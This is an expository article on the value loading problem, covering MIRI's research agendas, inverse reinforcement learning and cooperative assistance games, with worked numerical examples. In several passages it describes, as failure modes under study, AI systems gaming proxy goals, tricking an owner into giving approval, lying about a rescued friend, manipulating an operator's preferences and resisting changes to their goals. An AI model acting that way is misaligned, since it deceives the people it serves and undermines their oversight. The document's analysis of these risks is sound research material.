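# Inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games as reformulations of the value loading problem

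## The value loading problem and the questions MIRI posed in 2014 and 2015

The value loading problem is the problem of getting a machine to have the goals its makers intend. It matters most for superintelligence, meaning machines that outdo the best human minds in practically every field, because a machine that skillfully pursues a slightly wrong goal could do great harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, credited the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the term in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) and called the problem the most important issue in superintelligence.

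In 2014 and 2015 MIRI broke the value loading problem into a list of technical questions. Machine learning researchers have approached much the same problem through inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and assistance games. IRL infers what someone wants from what they do. In an assistance game, a human and a machine work towards the same goal, but only the human knows what it is. Both methods treat the goal as an unknown for the machine to estimate. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) still starts from the premise that safe artificial agents must be able to learn what humans value, and gives IRL as the existing method. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) apply IRL to whole systems of values.

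### Why programmers cannot just write the goal down

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) imagines a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness. The programmer needs a utility function, a rule that scores each possible world in proportion to the happiness in it. No programming language has "happiness" as a primitive, and a philosopher's paraphrase only replaces one undefined term with several. The definition has to continue until it reaches mathematical operators and the addresses of memory registers. Justice, freedom or ecological balance would pose the same problem.

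If a machine is given a simple goal that usually accompanies what we want, a strong optimiser can achieve that goal without producing what we want. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) considers the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's suggestion that a machine might acquire curiosity and a taste for beauty if its goal were to find sensory data that it can learn to compress. A strong optimiser could score well more easily by doing something that resembles neither art nor science. It could build devices that generate cryptographic secrets, feed itself a long stream of encoded data, and then reveal the key, which would reduce the apparent noise to a simple pattern. Bill Hibbard's proposal to maximise the outward signs of human happiness fails in a similar way, since cheap animatronics can produce those signs.

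Soares explains the pattern by analogy with linear programming, where the maximum of an objective lies at a corner or along an edge of the space of possibilities. The analogy suggests that the best-scoring outcome for most goals will also sit at some extreme. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that an optimiser whose objective depends on only k of n variables will often push the rest to extreme values, and that people may care about one of those. Patches help little, because each prohibition closes one route to a high score and leaves the machine searching for the nearest open one. Programmers also cannot count on having thought of every variable. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described a genetic algorithm that was set to evolve an oscillating circuit but instead turned tracks on its motherboard into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers.

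How bad this is depends on what human values are like. Soares assumes without argument Yudkowsky's thesis that they are complex and fragile, meaning that no simple seed generates them all and that getting one dimension wrong could destroy nearly all the value. *Superintelligence 20*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, reports an objection from the philosopher Toby Ord, who advises less confidence in the complexity thesis because he ties it to moral anti-realism, a minority view among philosophers. That connection seems weak, because even if moral truth is simple, a machine told to cure cancer still needs to know many specific things about what its operators would mind.

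The same post includes an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who thinks Bostrom greatly overstates how hard ethics is. Davis notes that Bostrom compares ethics with computer vision but takes for granted that AI will solve vision. He also argues that a machine capable of manipulating people would need a good grasp of what they consider moral. So Davis would name some admirable people, all dead so that the machine cannot manipulate their opinions, and instruct it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. But the machine would have to infer from biographies what those people would have thought, which is already learning values from data. It would also have to act on the answer as well as know it.

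### Goals as reward functions

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves its behaviour by trial and reward. Its standard way of expressing a goal is a reward function, which gives a number to each state or action. In the notation of Poole and Mackworth's *The Essence of Intelligence* (2026), the environment at time t is in a state Sₜ, the agent takes an action Aₜ, and it receives a reward Rₜ. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the present state and action. The states, actions, transition probabilities and reward function make up a Markov decision process, called "Markov" because the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state.

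Rewards arrive at different times, so the agent needs a way to add them up. The usual one multiplies each later reward by a further discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, and calls the sum the return:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

When outcomes depend on chance, the agent compares policies by expected return, which is the probability-weighted average of G over all possible outcomes. An optimal policy has the highest expected return.

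Take a robot that carries a sandwich from a kitchen to an office. It can cut across a lawn, which takes two moves, or go round by a path, which takes three. Arriving earns 10, stepping on the lawn costs c, every other move earns nothing, and γ is 0.9. The returns are:

- across the lawn: −c + 0.9 × 10 = 9 − c
- round by the path: 0 + 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1

The shortcut is better whenever c is below 0.9. If wet grass trapped the robot permanently one time in ten, the expected return of the shortcut would drop to 8.1 − c, and the path would be at least as good whatever the value of c. If a programmer specifies the reward for arriving but forgets about the grass, c is effectively set to zero. The robot then tramples the lawn on a dry day, which is a small example of Russell's neglected variable.

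All of this takes the reward function as given. Value loading is the problem of supplying it. Poole and Mackworth treat "Where do values/goals/preferences come from?" as a separate question from what an agent should do. *Reward/value learning for reinforcement learning*, a post on formalising how AIs might learn human values, starts from a decision process with states, actions, observations and transition probabilities but no reward function.

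### Learning the goal instead

Bostrom considered several ways to give a machine values, which *Superintelligence 20* summarises. Programmers could write the values by hand, breed digital agents and select those with good values, or reward a reinforcement learner for good conduct. They could also copy whatever mechanism lets humans acquire values as they grow up, or give the machine temporary goals and replace them once its concepts are rich enough. Timing is a problem for all of these methods, because a machine may be unable to represent any humanly meaningful value before it is intelligent, and may be able to resist having its goals changed once it is superintelligent.

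Another option, which Bostrom calls value learning, is to give the machine a fixed final goal and have it find out what that goal amounts to. Bostrom illustrates this with a sealed envelope containing a description of some values. The machine's goal is to realise those values, but it starts without knowing what they are. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, traces the idea of learning values during development to Daniel Dewey in 2011 and to Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt in 2012, and likens it to the way children learn their values.

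Dewey's version is the precise one. As *Value learners & wireheading* explains it, the agent has a probability distribution over utility functions and a rule for updating that distribution on its interaction history, the record of everything it has observed and done. To choose an action it goes through every possible future history, and weights each one by the chance of bringing it about and by the distribution over utility functions that would hold if it came to pass. In symbols, with h for the history so far, h′ for a possible future history and U for a candidate utility function, the agent picks the action a that maximises

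Σ P(h′ | h, a) × Σ P(U | h′) U(h′),

where the outer sum runs over futures and the inner one over candidates. The sandwich robot makes a small case of it. Suppose it assigns probability p to the hypothesis that its owner minds about the lawn (c = 2) and 1 − p to the hypothesis that the owner does not (c = 0). The shortcut is then worth 9 − 2p on average, against 8.1 for the path, and the robot goes round as soon as p exceeds 0.45. It need not be sure about the lawn to spare it.

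*Superintelligence 21*, the reading group's next post, uses an example to distinguish value learning from ordinary reinforcement learning. An owner keeps commenting that certain actions are "friendly". A reinforcement learner rewarded by that word does best by getting the owner to say it as often as possible. A value learner treats the word as evidence about something hidden, so tricking the owner into saying it would only make the evidence less reliable.

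One participant in the group's discussion disputed the distinction, objecting that the owner's word creates the positive examples, so "do whatever makes the owner say it" fits the training data perfectly well. The reply was that a learner will not draw that conclusion if its model treats the word as a consequence of value and never as its cause. The reply seems right, but it means that Dewey's agent is only as good as its human model, which is its assumption about how people's words and actions arise from what they value. Another participant asked why anyone should expect the pool of candidate utility functions to contain an adequate one. Dewey's formula does not address this question, since it takes the pool as an input.

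Someone also has to specify, at least indirectly, what the machine should learn about. Paul Christiano suggested using the value function that a mathematically specified virtual human would report after enormous amounts of computation. Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, explored having the machine defer to the values of other AIs that may exist elsewhere in the universe, as a fallback in case the best proposals prove too hard to implement. Neither was close to anything a programmer could have built in 2014.

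### The questions in MIRI's agenda

MIRI's research agenda first appeared as Soares and Fallenstein (2014), *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, and was later revised as Soares and Fallenstein (2014), *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. It names three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues its goals, specifying beneficial goals formally, and making sure the agent cooperates while its programmers correct their inevitable mistakes. Most of the agenda covers reliable pursuit, including decision theory and reasoning about logical facts one has not yet worked out, where Soares and Fallenstein saw the largest number of tractable questions. Value learning takes up about two of the eleven pages, under the title "The Value Learning Problem" in the original version and "Value Specification" in the revision. Soares's 2015 paper, which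 MIRI's *New report* announced as the last of six reports supporting the agenda, discusses value learning at length.

The problems that bear on value loading are these.

- Multi-level world-models: how can a machine build, out of sense data, a model of the world at several levels of description, in a form that allows ontology identification? Ontology identification means finding the things a goal refers to inside the machine's own model, for example finding diamond in a model of physics that no longer has atoms as basic objects. Soares and Fallenstein list it under reliable agents, but learning from labels depends on it.
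- Ambiguity identification: given a set of training data and a world-model, how can a machine find the dimensions that the data neglect? The purpose is to put questions about them to the operators before acting.
- Operator modeling: how can a machine model its operator in such a way that it can extract the operator's preferences from the model? The method must keep working as the model becomes arbitrarily accurate and comes to represent the operator as one more part of the physical world.
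- Normative uncertainty: what ought one to do when one is uncertain what one ought to do? Soares and Fallenstein label this one philosophical and the others technical. It arises because the operators may themselves be unable to answer some of the questions the machine needs answers to.
- Corrigibility: what sort of reasoning reflects the fact that an agent is incomplete and may have dangerous flaws? The agenda places it under error tolerance, apart from value learning, because an agent that is learning its values could still have reason to resist changes to the way it learns them.

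Soares and Fallenstein want to know exactly what problem a system solves and why it can be expected to solve it. Good performance in tests or in practice is not enough to establish this. They want a description of value learning like the one Claude Shannon gave for chess in 1950, when he described an ideal player in terms of game trees and backtracking. No machine could search the whole tree, but programmers could see from the description what their shortcuts had to approximate. This standard makes the later work in machine learning easier to judge, since a formal model of the problem can count as progress for MIRI even if nobody can run it.

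### Labelled outcomes and "do what I mean"

Soares's paper describes two designs. In inductive value learning, the machine builds a causal model of the world, predicts the outcomes of its available actions and rates them, and training data adjust the ratings. Soares compares this to recognising cats in video, because nobody can write the rule by hand, but people can label examples and train a recogniser. In value learning, the examples are outcomes labelled by how good they are. This design faces difficulties with corrigibility, ontology identification and ambiguity identification. Ambiguity is especially hard to resolve, because the machine could ask about wind patterns in its first week and differences in elevation in its second, and not ask whether people need brains until long after the programmers had lost interest.

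After that failure, Soares turns to the other design. A machine with a good model of human beings may already hold the information that people care more about brains than about breezes. The programmers could designate part of its world-model as the model of the operator, add explicit rules for extracting preferences from that part, and use those preferences to set the ratings. Soares calls this a "do what I mean" architecture. One example he gives is IRL as Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formulated it in 2000, in which an agent tries to identify another agent's reward function and then maximise it.

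Soares thought IRL was a good start but incomplete, because preferences are about the world and existing versions of IRL captured them only through observations. Suppose an operator has a friend who must go into hiding. The machine can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, report that all is well, and spend the savings on making the operator's life more pleasant. If the operator trusts the report, the second option produces more agreeable observations, but hardly anyone would choose it knowing the facts. Part of this is easy to fix in theory, because a decision process like the one in *Reward/value learning for reinforcement learning* separates hidden states from observations, so a reward can depend on where the friend really is. The machine must still locate the friend in its own model of the world, which is the ontology identification problem again.

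A "do what I mean" machine can also go wrong in a new way, by making the operator's preferences easier to satisfy. This can raise its score because its ratings depend on those preferences and its actions affect the operator. Forbidding it to influence the operator would not work, because every question it asks influences the operator. Soares thought the extra machinery might make it possible to cover the full complexity of human values without a perfect training set. He judged this capability critical in the long run and hard to make immediate progress on.

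Neither design addresses normative uncertainty. Given a goal such as "what I would want if I had more knowledge and time to think", the machine might search for the moral arguments that would settle the operator's views. Among ordinary people, an argument that persuades clever sceptics is often valid, but a superintelligent search could find invalid arguments that are almost irresistible. Asking the operator to label such an argument as valid or invalid does not help, because hearing it may be enough to convince them that it is valid.

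### The 2016 agenda

According to MIRI's *May 2016 Newsletter* (2016), half of the institute's team took up a new programme focused on machine learning that month. The programme's plan, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, sets aside the theory of reliable agents and lists eight topics in value specification and error tolerance. The first is ambiguity identification, now linked to the existing field of active learning, in which a program selects the examples for people to label. The problem of the friend in hiding returns as the topic of "generalizable environmental goals", and corrigibility becomes part of a wider effort to remove incentives to deceive operators or compete with them for resources. IRL appears under the topic of imitating humans. Taylor and colleagues credit it with human-level control of model helicopters, but warn that it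 may not scale safely because it assumes that people are optimising a reward function, when they are often irrational or ill-informed. The first paper on assistance games, new that year, gets one sentence under the topic of human oversight of machines. The plan still calls for strong guarantees, in the form of assurances that a system makes no significant mistakes at all after a certain period.

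## Inferring a reward function from behaviour

IRL computes a reward function from behaviour, reversing ordinary reinforcement learning, which computes behaviour from a reward function. As Arora and Doshi (2018) note in their survey, this means nobody has to specify the reward function by hand.

An IRL algorithm takes three inputs. The first is a record of behaviour, either a complete policy or a set of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. The second is a model of the environment, given as a Markov decision process without its reward function. The third is a human model, which describes how the person's reward function relates to their behaviour. The algorithm outputs a reward function, or a probability distribution over reward functions, which a programmer can give to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to work out what the machine should do.

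### Rewards that make the behaviour optimal

The simplest human model is a person who always acts optimally. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, began there, with a learner that already knows the person's whole policy. Write a∗ for the action the policy picks in each state. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

(P_a∗ − P_a)(I − γP_a∗)⁻¹ R ≥ 0.

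R lists the reward of every state, P_a is the table of transition probabilities for action a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_a∗)⁻¹R gives the value of each state, which is the expected return for someone who starts there and always acts as the person does. Multiplying by P_a∗ gives the expected value of the next state after the person's usual action, and multiplying by P_a gives the same for the alternative. So the condition requires that, in every state, the expected value of the next state is at least as high after the person's action as after any other. Oh's lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives this from the definition of an optimal policy. The reward of the present state is the same whatever the person does, so it cancels, leaving only the expected values of the next state to compare.

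Suppose the robot from the sandwich example watches its owner carry the sandwich, and the owner goes round by the path. Let g be the reward for arriving and c the penalty for stepping on the lawn. The path is worth 0.81g and the lawn 0.9g − c, so taking the path is optimal exactly when c ≥ 0.09g. With g at 10 this gives c ≥ 0.9, the same threshold as before, but now used to infer the penalty from the route. Every pair of values that satisfies the inequality is consistent with the owner's choice, including g = c = 0, because someone who cares about nothing has no reason to prefer either route.

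Ng and Russell call this degeneracy, and they use linear programming to pick one reward function from the set. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains, the program maximises the gap in value between the observed action and the next best one, with a cap on the size of any reward and a penalty that pushes most rewards to zero. In the sandwich case the gap is c − 0.09g. If the kitchen door is the only place where the owner has a choice, and the penalty weight lies between 0.09 and 1, the program sets c to the cap and g to zero. The procedure always returns an answer, but this one is plainly wrong, since it describes an owner who hates the lawn and does not care whether the sandwich arrives.

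### Matching feature counts

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, aimed to produce good behaviour rather than find the right reward function. Their example is highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, pedestrians, the kerb and a slight preference for the middle lane. They wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe they could specify these trade-offs. They therefore assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w · φ(s), where programmers supply the feature map φ and the weights w are unknown. They also assumed that the expert tries to maximise this reward but does not necessarily succeed.

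Because the reward is a weighted sum, so is the value of a policy π. It equals w · μ(π), where

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

is the policy's expected discounted count of each feature. Two policies with the same counts have the same value whatever the weights are. The learner therefore looks for a policy whose counts lie within a small distance ε of the expert's. With the weights scaled so that their absolute values sum to at most 1, such a policy loses at most ε by the expert's own standards. The search goes as follows.

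1. Start with an arbitrary policy and compute its feature counts.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is no more than ε, stop.
4. Otherwise compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

Some mixture of the collected policies, chosen by a weighted coin toss at the start of each run, then matches the expert closely enough.

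In the sandwich example, suppose the features are "on the lawn" and "arrived". Taking the path gives feature counts of (0, 0.81), and crossing the lawn gives (1, 0.9). An owner who takes the path nine days in ten and crosses the lawn otherwise averages (0.1, 0.819). A robot that crosses the lawn on a random tenth of days matches those averages exactly and gets the same score as the owner, whether the owner crossed as a treat, in an emergency or by mistake.

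Abbeel and Ng proved that the search ends after a limited number of rounds and that a limited number of demonstrations is enough. For k features, a discount factor γ, a tolerance ε and a permitted failure probability δ, 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ) demonstrations suffice. With five features, a discount factor of 0.9, a tolerance of 0.5 on values that can reach 10, and 95% confidence, this is about 21,000 demonstrations. This worst-case figure does not grow with the number of states. If the true reward includes something the features leave out, the loss grows with the size of the omission.

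Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that the algorithm may never recover the expert's reward function, which corresponds to what is written inside Bostrom's sealed envelope. This hardly matters for teaching a machine to drive, but it matters a good deal for value loading, because the algorithm is guaranteed only to perform about as well as the expert, and only in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations.

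### A person who usually picks the better action

Strict optimality can explain an owner who takes the path on nine days and the lawn on the tenth only if both routes are optimal, which requires c to be exactly 0.09g. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reports that Brian Ziebart and colleagues criticised margin methods in 2010 for treating the demonstration as clearly better than every alternative. Real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, and the features always miss something the expert cared about.

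The usual remedy is Boltzmann rationality, a human model in which better actions are exponentially more likely:

P(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(βQ(s, a; θ)).

The reward parameter θ specifies a candidate reward function. Q(s, a; θ) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting well from then on, if θ gives the true reward. Dividing the right-hand side by its sum over all available actions turns it into probabilities. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the best action becomes nearly certain. The odds between two actions depend only on β times the gap in their values, so mistakes that lose more expected return are less likely.

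A single update is easy to do by hand. Suppose there are two hypotheses. Under θ₁, action a is worth 1 more than action b, and under θ₂ it is worth 1 less. Let β be 2, and let each hypothesis start at 50%. Then

- P(a | θ₁) = e² / (e² + 1) = 7.39 / 8.39 ≈ 0.88
- P(a | θ₂) = 1 / (e² + 1) ≈ 0.12

The person does a. By Bayes' rule, the probability of θ₁ becomes

0.5 × 0.88 / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.88.

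Observing a again would raise the learner's confidence to 98%, and observing b instead would return it to 50%. If β were 0.5, the first observation would have raised it only to 62%. The learner's confidence therefore depends heavily on how reliable it assumes the person to be.

Dewey's value learner needed a rule for how evidence changes the probability of each utility function, and this supplies one. Suppose the robot starts out only 20% sure that its owner minds about the lawn (c = 2 rather than 0). That is below its 45% threshold, so it would cut across. Then it sees the owner take the path once. With β = 2, the owner has a 90% chance of taking the path if they mind and a 14% chance if they don't, so the robot's estimate rises from 20% to 61%, and it takes the path too.

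### Bayesian and maximum entropy IRL

In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* turned this kind of update into a general method. The learner begins with a prior distribution over reward functions, multiplies it by the Boltzmann probability of every action it has seen, and ends with a posterior distribution, so it no longer has to choose a single reward function. Indifference also no longer explains the behaviour perfectly, because an owner who cared about nothing would take each route half the time. After ten walks in a row by the path, the odds of c = 2 over indifference have grown by a factor of more than 350. Many other reward functions still fit the behaviour equally well.

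According to Rawat and Rust, Ramachandran and Amir also showed that Ng and Russell's margin method amounts to finding the most probable reward function under an unstated prior that most rewards are close to zero.

The posterior rarely has a simple formula, so Ramachandran and Amir sample from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through candidate reward functions that spends more time on the more probable ones. This is slow because the learner has to solve a planning problem for each candidate to see what it predicts. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) simplifies the computation at each step and gives the first algorithm of this type for continuous spaces.

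In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart and colleagues derived almost the same formula, starting instead from feature matching. Many policies can match the expert's feature counts, so they choose the one with the highest entropy, which is the most random and adds the least to what the data require. This gives a Boltzmann policy. The algorithm computes the expected feature counts of the policy implied by the current weights, then adjusts each weight by the expert's count minus the policy's. If the policy leads to treading on the lawn more often than the owner does, the weight on the lawn goes down. When the counts match, the weights also make the observed behaviour most likely.

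If an owner takes the path nine days in ten, the tenth day is now informative too. Odds of 9 to 1 imply a value gap of ln 9, about 2.2, between the two routes if β is 1. With a reward of 10 for arriving, the penalty for crossing the lawn must be about 3.1. If β is 2, the gap halves and the penalty falls to about 2. How often people choose the worse option therefore measures how strongly they prefer the better one, but only relative to an assumed β.

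The Bayesian and maximum entropy methods differ when a choice is followed by other choices. Ramachandran and Amir calculate Q as if the person will act perfectly from the next step on. The maximum entropy method uses a "soft" Q, in which later choices are random in the same way as the present one. In uncertain environments, the 2008 version of the maximum entropy method was biased towards risk-seeking because it counted the environment's randomness along with the person's. Ziebart and colleagues corrected this in 2010 with causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the person's choices.

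### Dynamic discrete choice

Economists estimate the same kind of model under the name dynamic discrete choice. Daniel McFadden developed the version for single choices in 1973, and John Rust, who co-wrote the 2026 review, extended it to sequences of choices in 1987. In this model the person always takes the best option, but each option's reward combines a part that the economist can model with a "shock" that only the person sees. If the shocks follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the person's choices look random from outside and follow the Boltzmann formula, where 1/β is the size of the shocks. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) likewise concludes that dynamic discrete choice and maximum entropy IRL reduce to the same mathematical object.

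The formula therefore has several readings. In Bayesian IRL, a departure from the best action is an error. In maximum entropy IRL, it reflects something like a taste for randomness, which Rawat and Rust doubt that people have. In economics, it reflects a reason that the observer cannot see. These readings predict identical frequencies for a single choice, so choice frequencies alone cannot show which is true, but the right behaviour for a helpful robot depends on the answer. If the owner crosses the lawn one day in ten by mistake, the robot should never cross it. If the owner crosses it when the person in the office is in a hurry, a robot that always goes round will sometimes serve the owner badly.

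Economists mostly want to predict what people would do under untried policies. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied so little that past data could not show the effect of a cut. In 2022, Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated Danish car owners' preferences and used them to simulate other tax rates. Rawat and Rust report that, in these simulations, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol left most citizens better off, raised more revenue from cars and reduced carbon dioxide emissions.

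Economists also state their assumptions about beliefs explicitly. The standard one, "rational expectations", is that people's beliefs about what will follow from their actions match the real probabilities. IRL usually assumes the same when it computes Q from the true transition probabilities. Economists can sometimes infer beliefs from a known reward instead. In a 2025 study of professional tennis, Anderson and colleagues took the reward as known, since a server wants to win the game, and inferred what servers believed about each direction of serve. Choices depend on both wants and beliefs, so a learner generally has to assume something about one to infer the other.

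### What people have used IRL for

Route choice suits IRL well because the options are clear and drivers leave long records. Ziebart and colleagues used over 100,000 miles of GPS data from taxi drivers in Pittsburgh to estimate how much drivers valued features such as road type and number of lanes. These estimates let the model predict choices on roads a driver had never used. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is a 2024 Google Maps project. It used 110 million trips to fit a reward function with 360 million parameters and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

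Roboticists have applied IRL to legged walking, driving over rough ground and predicting the paths of other road users. Later methods used neural networks to represent the reward function. In 2018, Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to walk, then disabled two of its legs. A version trained by imitation failed completely, while a version trained on an inferred reward function learned to crawl. This is good evidence that a reward function can carry over to a new situation where a copied policy cannot. The accompanying proof applies only to deterministic environments with rewards that depend only on the state.

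Lee and colleagues (2026), whose work Rawat and Rust describe, inferred the preferences of serial fiction readers from the text of the chapters and the readers' decisions to continue. They then simulated where a platform should place its paywalls. The estimates help the seller decide what to charge. IRL does not require a machine that learns a person's preferences to use them for that person's benefit.

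### IRL and the operator modeling problem

Soares and Fallenstein wanted an operator model to have extractable preferences and unlimited accuracy. IRL makes the preferences easy to extract because they are an explicit parameter, θ, which can be estimated statistically. Bayesian IRL also comes close to the standard they took from Shannon's chess player. The posterior over θ is exactly what the machine should believe about the preferences, given the behaviour and the human model, and practical algorithms approximate it.

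Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) treats the person as a fixed formula outside the world. The environment model describes what follows from each action, the Boltzmann formula describes how the person chooses actions, and learning changes only the reward parameters θ. More demonstrations make the estimate of θ more precise, and better physics improves the transition probabilities, but neither improves the formula. Suppose the owner takes the path instead of crossing the lawn because a sprained ankle makes soft ground painful. A detailed model of the owner's body would predict this, but an IRL program has to treat the choice as evidence about lawns or as noise, unless a programmer included the ankle's condition in the state.

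A far more accurate model of the person would predict behaviour better than the formula, but it would no longer contain θ, because a model of neurons has no variable labelled as reward. Soares wanted the operator model to remain usable when the machine stops treating the operator as a simple reward function and starts treating them as a changing part of reality, made of cells, atoms and quantum fields. IRL starts with the simple reward function and has no rule for changing to the more detailed model.

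A defender of IRL can reply that researchers may improve the formula gradually by adding parameters for what people believe or how far ahead they plan. That seems right for narrow tasks such as predicting a driver's route, which doesn't require modelling quantum fields. For the machines MIRI had in mind, however, a bad formula may be hard to detect. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* points out that any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability has a maximum entropy explanation. The model can therefore fit the behaviour perfectly even when the inferred reward differs from the real one, so a good fit does not show that the machine's model of humans is sound.

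Standard IRL treats θ as a constant, so it also cannot represent Soares's worry that a machine would change its operator's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. If the robot persuaded its owner to stop caring about the grass and then saw the owner start to cross the lawn, it would infer that the owner had probably never minded.

Standard IRL also separates watching from acting. The robot observes the demonstrations before it acts, and the method assumes that the person behaves as if the robot were not there. But an owner who wanted to teach the robot about the lawn might walk round it with exaggerated care, or stop and point at the grass. The Boltzmann formula would treat the careful walk as an ordinary trip to the office, and it does not account for pointing.

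## Assistance games: making the human a player who can teach

In an assistance game, the robot (meaning any AI system) shares the human's goal but has to learn what it is. The robot's owner therefore has a reason to walk round the lawn with exaggerated care, since this takes only a little effort now and improves what the robot does later.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined the game that researchers call CIRL. Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, who had both helped to develop IRL, co-wrote the paper. Alan Fern and colleagues had already studied robots that help a person with a hidden goal, but they modelled the person as part of the robot's environment. CIRL makes the person a second player, who can choose actions in order to teach the robot.

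### Two flaws in plain IRL

The first flaw Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in plain IRL is that a robot maximising its inferred reward function adopts the person's desires as its own. If it infers from someone's morning behaviour that they want coffee, it tries to get coffee for itself instead of for them. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Dylan Hadfield-Menell described such a robot washing its own face and then trying to drink the coffee. The remedy is to give the robot one permanent objective, maximising reward for the human, so that learning changes only its estimate of that reward. Bostrom's machine with the sealed envelope has the same design.

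The second flaw is harder to fix. IRL expects the person to make coffee efficiently, but this is a poor way to teach someone else to make it. A good teacher would explain the steps, show where the spare supplies are, and say what to do if the pot stays on the hotplate too long. A good learner would ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or practise even if the first cup is undrinkable. IRL doesn't allow for any of this, because the learner only watches the person perform the task.

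### The rules of the game

Formally, a CIRL game consists of

- a set S of world states, which both players observe;
- a set of actions for the human, Aᴴ, and one for the robot, Aᴿ;
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ);
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, and a reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ);
- a probability distribution P₀(s, θ) over the first state and the reward parameter;
- a discount factor γ.

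The game starts with a state and a value of θ drawn at random from P₀, and θ then stays fixed. The human sees θ but the robot does not. Both know P₀, so they share a prior. At every step, both players observe the state, act, see each other's action, and receive the same reward. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, and the optimal pair has the highest expected return.

The human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, though these rules require neither, because a better-informed robot earns more of the reward they share. Economists study a similar relationship between employers and employees, but employees have desires of their own, while the players in CIRL differ only in what they know.

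### One planner for two players

Cooperation between players who know different things is usually very hard to plan, because each has to consider everything the other might have seen. General algorithms for it need doubly exponential time. CIRL is easier because θ is the only thing the human knows and the robot doesn't.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a problem for a single planner, a coordinator who sees only what the robot sees and instructs both players before the human looks at θ. The coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that assigns an action to every possible θ, such as "make bread if you want a sandwich and chop tomatoes if you want soup". The coordinator's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), meaning one in which the planner cannot see the whole state. The full state is the pair (s, θ), so there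 are |S| × |Θ| states. Any pair of policies in the game corresponds to a coordinator's policy with the same expected return.

A planner in a POMDP can act optimally while remembering only its current probability distribution over the hidden part of the state. In CIRL the hidden part is θ, so the robot needs only the present state and its belief about θ, with no other record of what the human has done.

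The problem becomes simpler still once learning stops, as when the human teaches for a while and then leaves the robot to work alone. No later evidence can change the robot's belief, so a plan's expected return over the possible values of θ equals its return under the probability-weighted average of the reward functions. The robot should therefore act as if this mean reward were the true one. The sandwich robot did this when it gave probability p to a lawn penalty of 2 and treated the penalty as 2p. This shortcut fails while evidence is still coming in, because an action may also be worth taking for what it reveals or for the options it keeps open.

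### Paperclips and staples

A small example shows how teaching arises. A human and a robot make office supplies. The human values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The robot starts with a uniform prior over θ. The human moves first and makes two staples, one of each item, or two paperclips. The robot then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips.

Suppose the human's rule is to make two staples when θ is below 1/3, two paperclips when it is above 2/3, and one of each in between. Writing paperclips first, the robot sees (0, 2). Its belief is now uniform on [0, 1/3), with a mean of 1/6. At that mean, its options are worth

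- 90 staples: 90 × 5/6 = 75
- 50 of each: 50
- 90 paperclips: 90 × 1/6 = 15

so it makes staples.

An expert who ignored the robot would use a different rule. Two staples are worth 2(1 − θ) and one of each is worth 1, so this expert makes two staples whenever θ is below 0.5, and one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5. If the robot runs IRL on the assumption that it is watching such an expert and sees two staples, it puts the mean of θ at 1/4 and makes 90 more staples. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

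A human who can predict these responses should no longer behave like the expert. Making two staples leads to a value of 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ) = 92(1 − θ), while making one of each leads to 1 + 50 = 51. Making one of each is therefore better when θ is above 41/92, about 0.446. By symmetry, it is better than making two paperclips when θ is below 51/92, about 0.554. At θ = 0.49, choosing one of each over two staples reduces the value of the human's move by 0.02 but raises the value of the robot's by 4.1, because the human values 50 of each more than 90 staples.

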